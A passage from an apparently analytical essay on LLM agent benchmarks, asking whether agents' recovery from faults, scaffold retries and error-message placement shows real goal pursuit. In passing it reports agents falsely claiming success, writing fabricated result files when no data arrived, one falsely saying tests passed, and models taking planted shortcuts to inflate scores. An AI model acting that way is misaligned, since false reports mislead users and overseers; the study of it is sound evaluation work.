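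WebVoyager's software sends the agent to Google when it meets an error, which probably explains why server errors did less damage there. An agent that then finds the same information through Google is using a workaround the developers planned. Kara and colleagues suggest that during network errors the model realised that Google was also unreachable and reported the task as infeasible. But runs grew from 17.1 steps to 24.4, which looks more like a series of failed attempts than an early report.

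#### A pop-up that leads to another site

In a separate test on REAL, a pop-up offered free bitcoin, and its large green button led to a prank website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of the 112 tasks, Qwen2.5-VL in 97 and GPT-OSS in 110. Kara and colleagues wanted the agent to report immediately that the task was infeasible. GPT-4o did so in 3 tasks, Qwen2.5-VL in 15 and GPT-OSS in 2.

An agent that clicked on free bitcoin may only have been trying to clear an obstacle from the page, so the click doesn't show that its aim had changed. Agents usually dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. Their behaviour on the prank site is better evidence. Some recognised that the site was fake and tried to leave. In one shopping task, the agent typed "laptop" into the prank site's search box. It was still working on its task but had not noticed that it was no longer in the shop.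 Kara and colleagues report no success rates for the pop-up test, so the pop-up's effect can't be compared with that of the other faults.

### Buttons that need a double click

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the benchmark, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every task on the normal site and under six kinds of disturbance, with a limit of 100 steps. Scores are the share of intermediate checkpoints passed, so they are higher than the share of tasks completed would be. The table gives averages over the eight models.

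| Condition | Change to the site | Checkpoints passed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 53.9% | 62 |
| Noise in the code | Decoy elements and broken-up text | 49.8% | 64 |
| Failed actions | An action has a 35% chance of doing nothing | 46.1% | 67 |
| Distorted layout | Different text sizes, angles and positions | 45.8% | 64 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 73 |
| Double click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and a notice explains this | 31.3% | 87 |
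| Double click, unannounced | The same change without the notice | 26.2% | 91 |

Human participants passed every checkpoint in every condition. *RealGUINoise* (2026) also found that disturbed interfaces lowered every tested agent's completion rate on desktop and web tasks by 13.8% to 42.9% of the normal rate.

The distorted layout mainly makes controls harder to perceive, and it lowered scores by about eight points. The unannounced double click lowered them by almost 28, although the buttons looked the same. Most of this loss probably came from failing to operate the buttons. In 96% of the double-click runs, the agent took the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58.4% on the normal site, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. The agents had instructions to try another way of selecting an element, or slightly different coordinates, if an action failed. This advice encourages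 them to vary their method, but in the wrong way, because a button that needs a double click will not respond to a single click in a better place.

The notice explained the new rule but raised the score by only five points. Agents may have overlooked the notice or failed to act on it. They may also have lacked a command for a double click, but the published prompt abbreviates the list of available actions, so it doesn't show whether they had one. If they had none, the result reflects their tools more than their persistence.

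Runs under these conditions lasted about 90 steps on average, so agents rarely quit early. With the altered clicks, agents claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it.

### Hidden controls and false confirmations

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 519 tasks across seven websites. Each agent attempted each task once on the normal site and once with a change that a competent user could work around. Software checked the site's records after each attempt. Six agents that read the page as text, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, completed an average of 55.8% of tasks without the change and 32.9% with it. On a subset of 140 tasks, the change lowered human participants' first-attempt completion rate by 10.0 percentage points.

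One group of changes hides a control or blocks the obvious path, much like the moved checkout button. The agents' average success in this group fell from 37.8% to 30.6%, a fairly small loss and good evidence of plasticity in the tasks that the agents could do at all. The loss was also small, about 10 points, when they mainly had to wait or retry. Success fell much further, from 68.1% to 35.4%, when they had to check that an action had worked. Many of those changes involve a false success message. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged confirmation and stopped without looking at the order.

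Yin and colleagues label 75% of the text agents' classified failures as belief failures, 7% as action failures and 18% as overreach, which usually means the agent also changed something it should have left alone. These labels don't separate changes of aim from other failures, because a run counts as a belief failure whenever the agent declares it finished and a required change is missing. The agent that saved the kettle to a wish list would get this label too. Where the site has just reported success, a false belief is a more likely explanation than a change of aim.

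Three of the models were also tested with screenshots alone. In these runs, 57% of the classified failures were action failures, mostly the same action repeated. The tasks and models were the same, so the difference from the other runs must come largely from how the agents saw and operated the page.

### The same tasks on successive versions

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is the most carefully controlled comparison of page designs. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces that imitate different eras of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same, while search boxes move, menus appear or vanish, and some workflows change. Human participants succeeded about 97% of the time on every version.

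The agents used small open-weight models, and their success depended heavily on how they received the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks, depending on the version, when it read the page's code, and 2.6% to 21.4% when it saw screenshots with labelled clickable elements. The model had the same goals in both cases, so most of the extra variation is better explained by how well it perceived and operated the page than by a change in its goals.

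Ishmam and Marino also trained models on particular versions, which shows the effect of overlearning one route. Before training, Qwen-3 4B completed 22.0% of tasks on the oldest version and 18.8% on the fifth, which imitates today's web. After training on the oldest version alone, it completed 23.0% there but only 9.7% on the fifth. Training on the first five versions raised its success on the sixth, which it had not practised, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Varied practice thus increased the model's plasticity, under the definition used here, without changing the goals in its instructions.

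Two other studies gave agents a record of an old route. In *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), agents learned routines on one version of a site and could reuse them on another version or theme. With a method called ASI, success fell from 53.7% to 41.8%. But the agent called a stored routine only about once in ten tasks on the changed site, and most of those calls worked, so broken routines can't directly explain most of the loss. The new version may have been harder for this agent.

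*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) included the comparison needed to rule this out. It ran 180 tasks on real GitLab releases and tested each method on the new release both from a fresh start and with the memory the method had built on the old release. On GitLab 18, a method that stores past workflows completed 88 tasks from a fresh start and 62 with its old memory. A method that stores reasoning strategies completed 90 and 70, respectively. The old memories often contained details, such as button identifiers and page positions, that no longer applied.

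Fresh agents did better on the newer releases than on the old one. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that the new pages were easier for the browser software to handle, and perhaps closer to pages in the models' training data. A high score on a redesigned site may therefore reflect familiarity. Familiar designs don't always help, though. In *TimeWarp*, several text-reading agents did worst on the version that imitates today's web, which also has pop-up advertisements and more complicated code. Comparing fresh and old memory largely avoids this problem, because both runs use the same model on the same new page.

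It also gives the clearest evidence that a remembered route can hinder an agent in reaching its end. In at least 26 of the 180 tasks, the workflow method succeeded from a fresh start but failed with its old notes, though some of these reversals may be chance. El Hattami and colleagues' own system had 110 successes from a fresh start and 111 with its old memory. It stores each step as code, with a description of the procedure and the step's purpose. If the code no longer fits the page, the system falls back on the description, and then on the purpose alone. This is very close to James's fixed end and varying means, but the rule for moving from one means to the next is part of the scaffold.

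## How much recovery comes from the software around the model

The fallback rule in El Hattami and colleagues' system is part of its scaffold, and many agents use simpler rules of the same kind. A scaffold can recover from a fault before the model receives any sign of it, and even when the model makes every decision, the scaffold affects those decisions.

### One timeout, three places to retry

Suppose the agent looking for the monthly sales total queries the database while the server is overloaded. The request times out, but the same request would succeed a few seconds later. The tool client (the code inside the tool that contacts the server), the scaffold or the model can send it again.

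| Where the retry happens | What happens after the timeout | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tool client | The client sends the request again and gets the rows | The rows |
| Scaffold | The client reports a timeout, and the scaffold calls the tool again | The rows |
| Model | The scaffold passes the timeout on, and the model asks for the query again | An error message, then the rows |

In the first two cases, the conversation is the same as in a run without a fault, so a researcher who reads only the conversation would not know that anything had failed. *ToolRetryMiddleware*, a retry component in the small software library Synaptic, is advertised as providing "automatic recovery without surfacing errors to the model". The optional *tool retry* component in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, by default retries a failed call up to twice, after waits of about one and two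 seconds. If both retries fail, it normally puts the error details into the conversation and lets the agent continue, though a developer can make it stop the run instead.

Suppose again that a fault clears with probability 1/2 on each repeat. LangChain's two retries then clear 75% of such faults before the model sees them. If the tool client also repeats every request once, the two layers together send up to six requests, five of them retries, and clear

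1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

A model that gave up at the first error message would still have a recovery rate of 97% if it got the rest of the task right.

Measured recovery also depends on where experimenters inject the fault. If they replace the tool's response with an error between the tool client and the scaffold, retries in the scaffold can help, but retries in the client cannot. Two studies of the same agent could therefore report different recovery rates if they inject faults at different points.

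### Faults modelled on reported incidents

Most of the experiments so far used faults that researchers chose themselves. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used faults taken from bug reports. The team collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of tool code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the threads by type and duration of failure. In a sample of 117 threads, human annotators agreed closely with each other on both.

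Of the resulting faults, 91.3% are permanent, 8.0% are intermittent (they come and go), and 0.75% are transient. About 71% are explicit errors. People are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that disappears, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often tools fail.

MCP-Injector is software that sits between the scaffold and the tools. The study tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds: a plan-and-execute program from an existing benchmark, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times in each of three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that produced faults), for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and runs that crashed or timed out under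 faults scored zero.

Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23. Depending on the model and scaffold, 88% to 97% of runs with faults still ended with an answer, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes.

Much of this fall comes from how the injector works. It draws a fault at the first tool call, and if the fault is permanent, every later call to any tool fails in the same way. Neither retrying nor switching tools can succeed, so the agent can only answer from memory or admit failure. In one run, the agent said that it could not use the map search and offered to try another approach, and the judge gave it zero on every measure. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents lacked persistence.

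#### The larger model under faults

The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one. The larger model completed 91.1% of runs with faults and the smaller one 95.6%, though this difference could be due to chance.

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that scale does not improve fault tolerance for these two models, but their comparison could hardly have shown an improvement. The two models scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13), so the larger one had no clear advantage to preserve. The confidence interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. Most of the larger model's unfinished runs hit a 50-minute time limit, possibly because it ran more slowly on the desktop computer used for both models.

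#### The same models in three scaffolds

None of the three scaffolds automatically retried failed tool calls, so whether to retry was always up to the model. But what the model did after a failure depended heavily on the scaffold.

| Scaffold | Next call goes to a different tool | Next call goes to the same tool | No further call | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-execute | 68% | 21% | 11% | 8.3 |
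| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% | 1.9 |

The plan-and-execute scaffold requires the model to provide, in every round, a list of tool calls and a yes-or-no decision on whether to continue. In the other two scaffolds, the run ends as soon as the model writes a reply without a tool call, so giving up is the easiest thing to do. A researcher might conclude that these models persistently look for another way or that they give up easily, depending on whether the researcher saw only the first row or only the last.

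Some of the switching in the first row may not be a response to the fault. That scaffold sends several calls at once, and switching is classified only by which tool comes next in the log, so the next call could have been planned before the fault happened. The number of tool calls per run also did not change reliably when faults were present, as one would expect if the agents were largely following their usual plans.

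Agents lost the fewest points under faults in LangChain. Those in the plan-and-execute scaffold lost 0.93 points more (95% interval 0.01 to 1.86), and those in the OpenAI scaffold lost 0.84 more, with an interval that includes zero. Iannillo and colleagues call this effect suggestive. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the plan-and-execute agents met an average of 8.6 faulty responses per run, against about two in the other scaffolds. The scaffolds differed much more in what agents did after a fault than in how well they performed, which makes sense if no tool was working anyway.

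### Good answers without the tools

Some runs scored well even though the agent had no evidence from its tools. Iannillo and colleagues call this tool bypass. They count a completed run as a bypass if the judge gives it at least 4 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for using tools appropriately.

In one such run, the agent was supposed to convert units with a conversion tool, but it did the conversions from memory and never called the tool. The judge gave the answer 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The injector had no tool call to break, yet an overall success rate under faults would include this run.

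Tool bypass occurred in 27 runs with faults, 21 with the inactive injector and 16 without any injector, out of 450 runs in each condition, so most of it was probably not a response to a fault. The number rose with faults only in the OpenAI scaffold, from 3 to 9, and that could be chance. When the researchers gave runs with such low tool-use scores no credit for fulfilling a task, the fall under faults grew from 58% to 63%.

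An agent can bypass a tool without fabricating an answer. It can work out how many metres there are in a mile, which is enough for a user who only wants the number, but it cannot work out an account balance without a tool. The judge did not always distinguish these cases. One agent was asked to list upcoming conferences and, when its events tool was blocked, wrote that it must rely on its own knowledge. It scored 9.4 for the task and 9.8 for tool use, and the study classified the run as unaffected, even though conference dates change every year and an answer from memory could easily have been out of date.

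*ChaosLLM*, a smaller 2025 study by Iannillo, found an extreme case of the same problem. Three OpenAI models attempted five simple tasks with tools such as a calculator. When the tool never replied, 15 of 45 runs still ended correctly, but the agent had not called the broken tool in any of them. Those 15 runs contain no disturbance in Nagel's sense, so they are not evidence of persistence. ToolMaze avoids the problem by excluding runs that never encountered the fault from its recovery rate.

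In the same study, all 45 runs with a slow tool ended correctly because the scaffold waited for the reply before calling the model again. If the reply never came and the scaffold had no time limit, the model would never get another turn, however persistent it was.

### A plain loop and a self-reflecting loop

Researchers can also keep the model the same and change the loop it runs in. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared two well-known designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures and revises its approach. The paper tested both designs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the end state of each run.

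ReliabilityBench combines three kinds of difficulty in one measure, R(*k*, *ε*, *λ*). Here *k* is the number of times the agent attempts a task, *ε* is how heavily the experimenter has reworded the request, and *λ* is the level of faults. R is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, averaged over the tasks. This differs from an ordinary success rate. Suppose that an agent always succeeds at 16 of the 20 tasks and succeeds half the time at the other four. Its success rate is 90%, but for two attempts

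R = (16 × 1 + 4 × 0.5²) ÷ 20 = 85%

A user who runs the same task every day would care about the second figure. The measure is also better than a single run for assessing persistence, because applying Lee and McShea's definitions requires many trajectories.

The experiment measured only a small part of this surface. Gupta defined four fault levels, from no faults to failures in 25 to 30% of tool calls, but tested only the no-fault level and the level labelled 0.2, at which 17.5% of calls fail. Each agent attempted a task twice in each condition. Rewording the requests lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, averaged over runs with and without faults. A low R can therefore come from misread requests as well as from poor recovery.

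With Gemini, the plain loop recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (80.9%), and the self-reflecting loop from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that the plain loop's simpler retries worked better, but this is a conjecture, and the samples are small. Treating the faults as independent gives a rough 95% interval of about −3 to 31 points for the 13.5-point difference. Across all conditions, Gemini and GPT-4o differed by only 0.6 points, so the study shows no clear effect of either the model or the loop.

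Kaynar and colleagues read the result as consistent with their view that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable. At the least, it does not support the idea that agents persist better when they think more about their failures. About half of the injected faults were timeouts and temporary rate limits, which an agent can get past just by trying again.

### Recovery from a table of rules

Babu and Agrawal moved recovery out of the model altogether. The program that Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, describe watches each step, sorts any failure into a class and looks up what to do in a fixed table:

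- After a timeout, it waits and retries, switches to an equivalent tool or plans around the missing one.
- If a tool rejects an argument, it repairs the argument.
- If data is out of date, it fetches new data or asks another source.
- If two sources disagree, it checks a third.

The program then checks the result, and it stops after a set number of recovery attempts. In the main experiment, it ran 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and no language model.

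| Method | Success over all fault levels | Success at the two highest fault levels | Success with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | not tested |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Table of rules | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% |

(The last column comes from a separate experiment at two fault levels.)

When Babu and Agrawal removed the step that classifies failures, the success rate in runs where faults could occur fell from 99.3% to 95.7%. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing the right response to a failure, not just from making more attempts.

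The same people wrote the program, the tasks, the faults and the rules, which probably favoured the program. Its check for false data relied on the tasks' success criteria, so its perfect score against silent faults is unsurprising. The "unavailable tool" fault could disappear on a retry, because the software drew faults afresh for each attempt. Simple retries succeeded in 64.4% of those runs, and the table of rules in 75.3%. In a small test with a live model, all three recovery methods completed every task, which shows that the program can work with a model but not that it improves on retries.

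The program is most useful to the argument from recovery as a null model. Its table can reproduce some recoveries that look more intelligent than a retry, such as switching tools and checking a doubtful figure against another source, but only because its developers listed the failures and the substitutes in advance. It cannot reproduce a recovery in which an agent finds a substitute nobody listed.

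### Whether the scaffold's recoveries bear on goals

When the scaffold repairs a fault before the model sees it, the recovery is not evidence about the model's goals. An agent that wants the true sales total and one that wants only a finished-looking figure will both receive the rows, so their recovery will look the same.

Retries in the scaffold also hide differences that would otherwise show. Suppose that an agent with the right goal recovers from 80% of the transient faults that reach it, and an agent without that goal from 20%. A recovery is then four times as likely with the goal as without it. If LangChain's default retries clear 75% of the faults first, the overall rates become

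0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95% and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80%

and a recovery is only about 1.2 times as likely with the goal. The agents have not changed, but each recovery is now much weaker evidence.

The faults that remain are more informative, but they are a biased sample. In a test with 100 transient and 100 permanent faults, the same two retries would leave 25 transient ones and all 100 permanent ones. Permanent faults would then make up 80% of those reaching the model, instead of 50%. If a model in such a scaffold stops after an error message, stopping may be sensible, because retrying has already failed twice. To interpret that behaviour, a researcher needs to know what the scaffold did first and whether the model's context included that information.

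#### The whole system as the thing with the goal

A good objection to leaving out the scaffold is that the whole system of model, scaffold and tools may be what pursues the sales total. Recovery by the scaffold would then be one of the ways the system pursues it. Someone who sets an alarm and asks a friend to ring still means to catch an early train, even if the friend's call wakes them. Likewise, the falcon's reflexes are part of how it pursues its prey.

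Nagel's definitions allow this, because they do not require compensation to happen in a particular part of the system. On this view, Babu and Agrawal's program is goal-directed to some degree even without a model, much as a homing torpedo is. The nearest argument in the research on agents is about measurement. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three scaffolds and two models on 50 programming tasks and found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failures with both models. It argued that evaluators should therefore compare model-scaffold pairs.

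Attributing goals to the whole system raises a difficulty, because its parts may work towards different ends. A retry component is designed to produce a successful call, and it will repeat a query for the wrong month as readily as one for the right month. If the confirmation of a bank transfer gets lost, a scaffold that retries without checking may duplicate the transfer, even though the model was trying to make only one. This view therefore implies that a scaffold can remove a goal as well as make one more persistent.

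The alarm clock also differs from most scaffolds because the traveller set it, whereas a developer usually chose the retry rule before the task existed. The rule is good evidence that the developer wanted calls to succeed, but it is evidence about the model only if the model chose to use it, for example by writing its own retry script after an error.

A company that wants to know whether its payment agent will finish the job should test the whole system. A claim about the model alone also requires the persistence to appear in other scaffolds, since other developers will run the same model in them. The system may have a persistent goal that is lost when the model runs in a different scaffold.

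#### Testing a claim about the model

Using one scaffold for every model makes a comparison fairer, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls this the most direct response to the problem ("harness" means scaffold). But the result may still depend on the scaffold chosen, since *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing it can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark. The size of the effect also varies. In figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of software problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

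A better test runs each model in several scaffolds with the same faults, turns off automatic retries and counts only the faults that reach the model. If one model reroutes more often than another in every scaffold, the difference probably comes from the models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) applied part of this test to a different behaviour, taking planted shortcuts to raise a score without doing the task properly. GPT-5.4 took such shortcuts in 50.9% of runs in its usual scaffold and 58.0% in a shared one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took them in 71.1% and 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and Claude's rate was higher in both settings. The two gpt-oss models in MCP-Injector would be less consistent on such a test, because their most common response to a failed tool changed with the scaffold.

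## How prompts, error messages and training change recovery

The scaffold also determines how the model learns about a failure. It usually puts the tool's error text where the result would have gone, but it could also repeat the text in a user-role message or add a sentence of advice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* measures how these choices affect an agent's next action. The effects are large enough to raise doubts about recovery rates in general. An agent may retry whenever an error appears in one place but never when the same error appears in another, which makes it hard to describe the agent as simply persistent or not.

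### The same error in two places

The first experiment has 60 scenarios with invented data, in which a model looks up something like a flight, a parcel or a restaurant menu and the lookup fails. Each scenario comes with three kinds of error, and each kind has its own correct response:

- After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the call.
- After a fixable error, which names a bad value, it should call again with the right value.
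- After an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access, it should stop and tell the user.

In half of the conversations, the error stayed in the tool message. In the other half, the researchers deleted the failed call and its result, and added a "runtime note" to the user's request that described the call and repeated the error. They tested both placements with and without one sentence of guidance. For a transient error, the guidance was that the failure is temporary and the same call should succeed on a retry. They ran each of six open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on all 720 conversations. The models always produced the same output from the same input, so the run-to-run variation that complicates Kraishan's results does not affect these results.

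The table gives averages over the six models.

| Position of the error | Guidance | Repeated after a transient error | Corrected a fixable call | Stopped after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool message | No | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| Tool message | Yes | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Runtime note | No | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Runtime note | Yes | 100% | 100% | 83% |

When the error was in the tool message and there was no guidance, five of the six models repeated the call after a transient error in 0% to 37% of cases, but the same five did so in at least 95% of cases with the note. Over whole conversations of up to five turns, Qwen3-8B completed none of the transient cases in the ordinary form and 92% with the note and guidance, so a benchmark could report either figure as its recovery rate.

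The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call in 98% of transient cases even in the ordinary form, but it stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors. It was therefore calling the tool again almost regardless of the error. A test with only transient faults would make it look the most persistent of the six.

### Separating placement from guidance

Guidance alone helped some models recover from transient errors much more than others. In the tool message, the extra sentence raised correct repeats from 30% to 97% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 33% to 100% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Although the message indicated that a retry should work, correct repeats rose only from 37% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12% to 23% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 0% to 8% for Qwen3-8B.

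Placement alone raised repeats in all five of these models, but it could do so in two ways. The note might help a model take in what the error means, or it might just make another call more likely after any error. A simple difference helps to separate the two:

*D* = (share repeated after transient errors) − (share *not* stopped after unrecoverable errors)

A program that always retries gets a *D* of 100% − 100% = 0, and one that always stops gets 0% − 0% = 0. Only a system that responds differently to the two errors gets a high *D*. The results without any guidance are below, with *D* in percentage points.

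| Model | Tool message: repeated / stopped | *D* | Runtime note: repeated / stopped | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% / 100% | 37 | 100% / 30% | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% / 100% | 0 | 100% / 60% | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% / 2% | 0 | 100% / 0% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% / 100% | 12 | 95% / 100% | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% / 100% | 30 | 100% / 93% | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% / 100% | 33 | 100% / 100% | 100 |

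With the note, Qwen2.5-7B made more calls of every kind but was no better at judging when to make them. The last three models became much better at judging this, even though the error text was the same. They could evidently tell a dropped connection from a refusal, but without the note they mostly didn't act on the difference.

### Instructions to stop that depend on position

The researchers deleted the failed call when they added the runtime note, so the effects of the two changes could not be separated. A second experiment, with new scenarios and models of up to 70 billion parameters, adds a version that keeps the failed call and puts the note after it in a new user message. This version made the most difference for the Llama models. After unrecoverable errors, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, in 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and in 100%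 when the note followed it. Both notes had the same wording, which included an instruction to tell the user what had happened.

In follow-up tests to find the cause, Llama-3.1-8B stopped correctly in 0 of 60 cases when the failed call was deleted, even with the line "Do not call any tool again." When the failed call was kept and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. Without a new message, it stopped in 58 of 60 cases if the conversation already contained three of its own failed attempts. The model's behaviour depended on how the messages were arranged, and their wording made almost no difference.

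Other model families were much less sensitive to this change. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between the two notes was about a tenth of a point among the smaller models and two tenths among the larger ones. In conversations from real coding sessions, with errors added in 30 places, the note that followed the failed call raised the rate of correct actions by 34 percentage points over the ordinary message for both models tested, but they still chose correctly in under 60% of cases.

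Seeing a failed call in the conversation can also make a model more likely to repeat it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites an experiment by Gumaan (2026) on very small models, in which this raised the probability of repetition from 0.06 to 0.54. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text in front of them, so some retries may be little more than copying. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the histories of failed attempts at computer-terminal tasks, and models perform quite differently there than from a clean start. GPT-5 did comparatively badly from a clean start but much better in these recovery runs.

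### Effects on complete tasks

A better next action doesn't always lead to a better result. The researchers added a layer to the software that runs the model, which inserts a note with guidance after a failed call. The layer uses fixed rules to detect errors and choose the guidance. The researchers compared the same agents with the layer on and off.

On ToolMaze's single-route tasks with explicit faults, the layer raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. The small models gained 25.6 points on transient faults and 2.7 on permanent ones, so almost all of their improvement came from retrying. The larger models gained about the same on both, at 10 and 11 points respectively. None of the improvement came from rerouting, since these tasks have no second route.

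The layer's rules recognised too few errors to help more. They attached the right guidance to 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit error texts and none to 66.3%. A comparison program that was given the identity of the injected fault beat the layer by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, usually the weaker position. Accurate information about the fault therefore mattered as well as where the guidance was placed.

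On Kraishan's tasks, the layer had no measurable effect. Agreement with the reference state changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, and both intervals include zero. The layer corrects one decision, while the score depends on the state after a long conversation. The layer also gives no advice about a missing tool.

A small test with a real coding agent gives more direct evidence about goals. In six software projects, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one condition, the service refused every request and replied that it required an access token, which the agent did not have. The experimenters ran each project once with Qwen3-8B and once with Qwen3-32B.

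| Access refused | Requests per run | Reported the problem | Wrote a result file anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer off | 7.7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, layer off | 3.8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Both models, layer on | 1.0 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Any result file had to be a fabrication, because no data had arrived. The counts of reports without the layer are also inflated, because one of those seven messages claimed that the tests had passed, and two others came from runs that left an invented file behind. With the layer on, the agent read that neither a retry nor different arguments could fix the error, and that it should tell the user. As with RetryRealistic's honesty prompt, a short text was enough to replace invention with an honest report. However, there were only twelve runs, and the layer didn't always help. When the service failed only twice and then worked, Qwen3-32B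 passed all six runs with the layer and three without it, while Qwen3-8B passed two with it and three without.

### The argument from sensitivity to format

Someone determined to reach a meeting will look for another train whether they learn of a cancellation over a loudspeaker or by text message. If an agent looks for another way only when the news comes through one channel, its behaviour seems to depend on the channel rather than the failure, and attributing a goal to it explains nothing further. On Nagel's account, persistence requires compensation across a range of disturbances. If an agent compensates for an error but not for the same error two messages earlier in the conversation, that range is too narrow to be good evidence of a goal.

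The usual reply is that format affects whether the model registers the obstacle, while its goal stays the same. The high *D* values for Gemma and the two newer Qwen models fit this explanation well, because a change of position that added no advice made their responses more appropriate to both errors.

The explanation that models misunderstood the messages fits some of the other results badly. In the second experiment, a search of 3,261 text answers to unrecoverable errors found two invented readings, and the answers that the researchers read nearly always restated the cause of the failure, so models were evidently able to read an error in a tool message. It is also implausible that Llama-3.1-8B failed to understand an order to stop calling tools. Both experiments measured only what models did next. A direct check of understanding would be to ask them, at the same point in the conversation,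 what went wrong and whether repeating the call would help. A model that answers correctly and still doesn't retry has understood the obstacle.

Another explanation, more compatible with the model having a goal, is that a message's position may change what the model thinks the user wants. After a plain error in a tool message, a model may reasonably report that the service is down and leave the decision to the user, which the experiment counts as a mistake if the error was transient. A note attached to the user's own request looks more like an invitation to try again. Ignoring advice in tool messages can also be sensible, since anyone who controls a tool could plant instructions there. The researchers warn that their layer creates this risk, because it copies error text into a position where models give it more authority. Such an agent might consistently aim to do what the user wants while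 being only conditionally committed to any one task.

That defense works for models that respond appropriately once the message is in the right place, but not for Llama-3.3-70B. Given the same sentence about the same refusal, it stopped in either 2% or 100% of cases, depending on whether the record included the failed call. A sensible view of the user's wishes would not change that much because of a missing call. For such a model, a recovery rate from a single message format is very weak evidence of its goals.

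### Following the steps or serving the end

Instructions about a task raise a similar question, because an agent may carry out the steps it receives or use them to get what the user wants. When everything works, the two come to the same thing. Ao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *ResiliBench*, pulled them apart by giving agents step-by-step plans that were sometimes wrong. The benchmark has 5,040 tasks and 30 simulated tools, each with a basic success rate of 80% per call. At that rate, a task that needed five calls would go through without a single failure only

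0.8^5 ≈ 33%

of the time, so agents have to deal with failures as well as with the plan. They get ten turns.

One version of the prompt gives only the essential task information. Another adds a detailed plan, which the designers computed to maximise the chance of success with unreliable tools. A flawed version contains errors such as steps in the wrong order, the wrong tool, bad parameters or missing steps.

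| Model | No plan | Good plan | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3% | 60.1% | 20.0% |
| Average | 51.4% | 62.1% | 54.3% |

Gemini did far worse with a flawed plan than with none. Without a plan it completed over half of the tasks, so the flawed plan must have led it away from methods it would otherwise have found. Gemini seems to have followed the plan at the expense of the plan's purpose. GPT-4o-mini did better with a flawed plan than without one, presumably because it used the sound parts and corrected or skipped some of the rest. Gemini's loss was also unusually large, accounting for nearly three quarters of the total fall from good plans to flawed ones if the averages cover the same seven models.

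The scoring makes these results harder to interpret. An agent fully succeeds only if it uses all the tools correctly and in the proper sequence, so an agent that reached the same result by a different sequence would not get full marks. This is close to the wrong measure for testing whether agents pursue a goal, because it gives credit for following a procedure and leaves out some of the flexibility in choosing means that James looked for.

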